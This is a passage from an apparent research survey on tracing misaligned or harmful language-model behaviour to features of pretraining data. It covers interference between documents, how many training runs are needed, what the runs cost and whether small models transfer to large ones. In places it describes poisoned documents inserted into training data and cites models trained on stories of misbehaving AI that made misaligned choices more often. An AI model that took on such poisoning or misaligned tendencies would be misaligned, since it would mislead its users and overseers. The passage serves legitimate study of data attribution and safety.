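Interference, in which one document's effect depends on the others in the corpus, complicates retraining as well as attribution scores. In an invented example, two forums both contain contemptuous posts. A model trained without either forum belittles 2% of users. Adding either one alone raises this to 10%, and adding both raises it to 11%.

Removing the first forum from the full corpus would lower the rate by only one point, because the model would learn almost the same thing from the second. Adding the first forum to a corpus that contains neither would raise the rate by eight points. Both numbers are correct because the first forum's effect depends on whether the corpus also contains the second. A developer who removed the forums one at a time would conclude that neither mattered much and might keep both.

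The opposite error is also possible. If the rate stayed at 2% with either forum alone and rose to 11% only with both, removing either one would lower it by nine points. The two effects would add up to 18 points, although the forums together added only nine. Attribution methods that give each document a separate score can't represent this interaction.

Removing text also changes the weight of the text that remains. Tice and colleagues replaced the text they filtered out with repeated documents, so compared with the unfiltered model, their filtered model was trained without the removed text and more often on the repeated documents.

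Interference also limits how far researchers can save money by running several experiments in one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments in a single training run of 210 billion tokens. Some of them inserted invented facts, poisoned documents or answers to test questions into the data. Together, the ten experiments changed 1.8% of the data. The researchers repeated this with models of four sizes, up to 2.7 billion weights, and reproduced the findings of five earlier studies.

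The approach is valid if each experiment's outcome has the same probability distribution regardless of which other experiments are present. Bordt and Pawelczyk devised a way to check this before the main run. For each experiment, they continue training a partly trained model for a few steps, with about 1% of the data replaced by text from that experiment, and measure the outcomes of all the others. When they applied the check to test questions, training on the answers to one science test, ARC-Easy, raised accuracy on another, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points. They found no such dependence among their ten experiments, although the check was unsuitable for one.

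Experiments on the causes of harm would be much harder to combine, because sarcasm, bad advice and stories about villainous AI might all affect the same misalignment score. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when experiments target similar behaviours. Their check for interactions also uses only brief training, so it could miss interactions that develop over a full run.

### How many training runs are enough?

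Even without interference, chance differences between training runs can hide the effect of a feature. For an experiment with two groups of models, called arms, the usual formula is

*runs per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation between runs ÷ effect)²*

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power. If runs vary by a standard deviation of 2 points and the true effect is also 2 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 1 = 15.7. The experiment needs about 16 runs per arm, or 32 in total. If the true effect were only 1 point, it would need 63 runs per arm.

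Separating a feature from its source can take even more runs. With four datasets (sarcastic and sincere text from each of two sources), 32 runs in total are still enough to detect a main effect of 2 points. But detecting a 2-point interaction, meaning that sarcasm's effect differs by 2 points between the sources, takes about 128 runs.

Asking each model more questions does not reduce the variation between runs. Training the models in pairs, with the same starting weights and data order in both arms, is a better way to reduce the number of runs needed. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, eight pairs are enough instead of 16.

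The standard deviation of 2 points is an assumption, and there is little evidence on how much harmful behaviour varies between pretraining runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 runs of small models, ten for each of five sizes. Accuracy was mostly stable, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers whose loss spiked during training. Scores for gender bias varied widely, which the researchers attribute to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models. If they are right, better tests of harm could reduce the number of runs needed.

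Fine-tuning the same model on the same data can also produce different results. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models three times on the same instructions and measured their cognitive biases. Some biases were close to zero in one run and much stronger in another, though averages over the runs were more reliable.

The table gives the cost of a 32-run experiment at two dollars per processor-hour, the price used earlier for Olmo 3.

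| Model | Processor-hours per run | Hours for 32 runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B with 4chan text, up to 25.7 billion tokens | up to 192 | up to 6,144 | about $12,000 |
| 6.9-billion-weight model of Tice and colleagues, 550 billion tokens | about 20,000 | 640,000 | about $1.3 million |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | about 1.38 million | 44 million | about $88 million |

A university group could afford the first, but the model would be too limited for many tests of harm. Testing one feature with the third costs as much as training 32 large models.

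Detecting a large effect takes far fewer runs. Tice and colleagues trained one model per dataset. If their runs also had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The fall from 45% to 31% after they removed text about AI would then be very unlikely to be chance. The rise from 45% to 51% after they added documents about misbehaving AI would be only about twice the standard deviation of the difference.

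Researchers can also start from one partly trained model and repeat only the last stage. If cost is proportional to the number of tokens, repeating Tice and colleagues' 50-billion-token mid-training stage 32 times would cost roughly $116,000. This approach would test a feature's effect late in training, which may differ from its effect when present throughout. All the models would share the same early training, so the experiment would not measure any variation that arises there.

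### Can small models stand in for large ones?

Small models are a reasonable guide to which corpus gives better general performance. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 corpora with three random seeds. When two corpora were compared, the one that gave better results at 150 million weights also did so at one billion in about 80% of cases, against 50% for guessing. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data had similar effects on the losses of models with 57 million and 760 million weights, although how similar they were depended on the test text and the size of the small model.

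These results are less reassuring for research on harm. The 80% accuracy across 25 different corpora probably includes many easy comparisons, whereas a corpus with one feature removed may be almost identical to the original. *DataDecide* also tested abilities such as reasoning, not harmful tendencies.

Some effects appear only in larger models. Longpre and colleagues found that each year of difference between the pretraining text and the test reduced performance by an average of 0.41 points in models with 1.5 billion weights, but by only 0.08 points in models with 20 million. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the effects of their changes to the data generally grew with model size. Poisoned documents worked even at 179 million weights, but adding mathematics problems improved reasoning only in models with at least 546 million. A null result in a small model therefore does not show that a feature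 is harmless.

The variation between runs may change with size as well. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of language models trained from different random seeds. Late in training, the predictions of larger models became more alike again, while those of smaller models did not. If harmful behaviour follows the same pattern, experiments on small models would overestimate the number of runs that a large model needs. It may not, because two models can predict ordinary text almost identically and still behave differently when a user asks for something dangerous.

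Attribution scores may not transfer well between models either. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores worked best for filtering the data of the model that produced them. Scores from a small model would therefore probably be less effective for filtering a large model's data, although the experiments covered only fine-tuning.

Finally, small models can't perform some of the behaviours that researchers most want to explain. Tice and colleagues tested their 6.9-billion-parameter models with choices between two written options because the models lacked the abilities needed for realistic tests involving tool use.

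### The studies that come closest

Each of the following studies includes some of the steps needed to trace a harmful behaviour to a feature of a full corpus.

| Study | Text covered | Control for topic or source | Outcome | Test of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | C4 and the Pile | None | Toxic output | Training whole models |
| Tice and colleagues | 550 billion tokens, mostly web text | None in the filtering experiment | Misaligned choices | Training whole models |
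| Banaei and colleagues | One mid-training stage | Pairs from the same source | How well the model predicts a document | Repeating the stage |
| Matlin and colleagues | Olmo 3's pretraining corpus | 576 combinations of topic and format | Accuracy on four tests | Unlearning |
| Vetter and colleagues | One million web pages | Equal numbers from 24 topics | Misaligned answers | Fine-tuning |

Tice and colleagues come closest to a full test of harm, but they began with a suspected topic instead of using attribution scores to find the documents responsible. Their main experiment also had no comparison model trained with the same amount of other text removed at random.

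Vetter and colleagues did search for the documents, in a sample balanced by topic. But they ranked all the pages together, so a topic could still be overrepresented at the top. For some villain-related patterns, a few topics were overrepresented among the pages that activated the pattern most strongly. To test whether such pages cause misalignment, researchers would have to add them to the pretraining data or remove them, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford to do.

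Combining the strengths of these studies would be difficult even with enough money, because dividing a corpus finely by topic, format and source leaves many groups with few or no documents that have the suspected feature. The scores may also fail on datasets too small for cost to be the main problem. In the small-scale filtering of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, which used about 25,000 documents, removing the highest-scoring documents rarely worked better than removing random ones.
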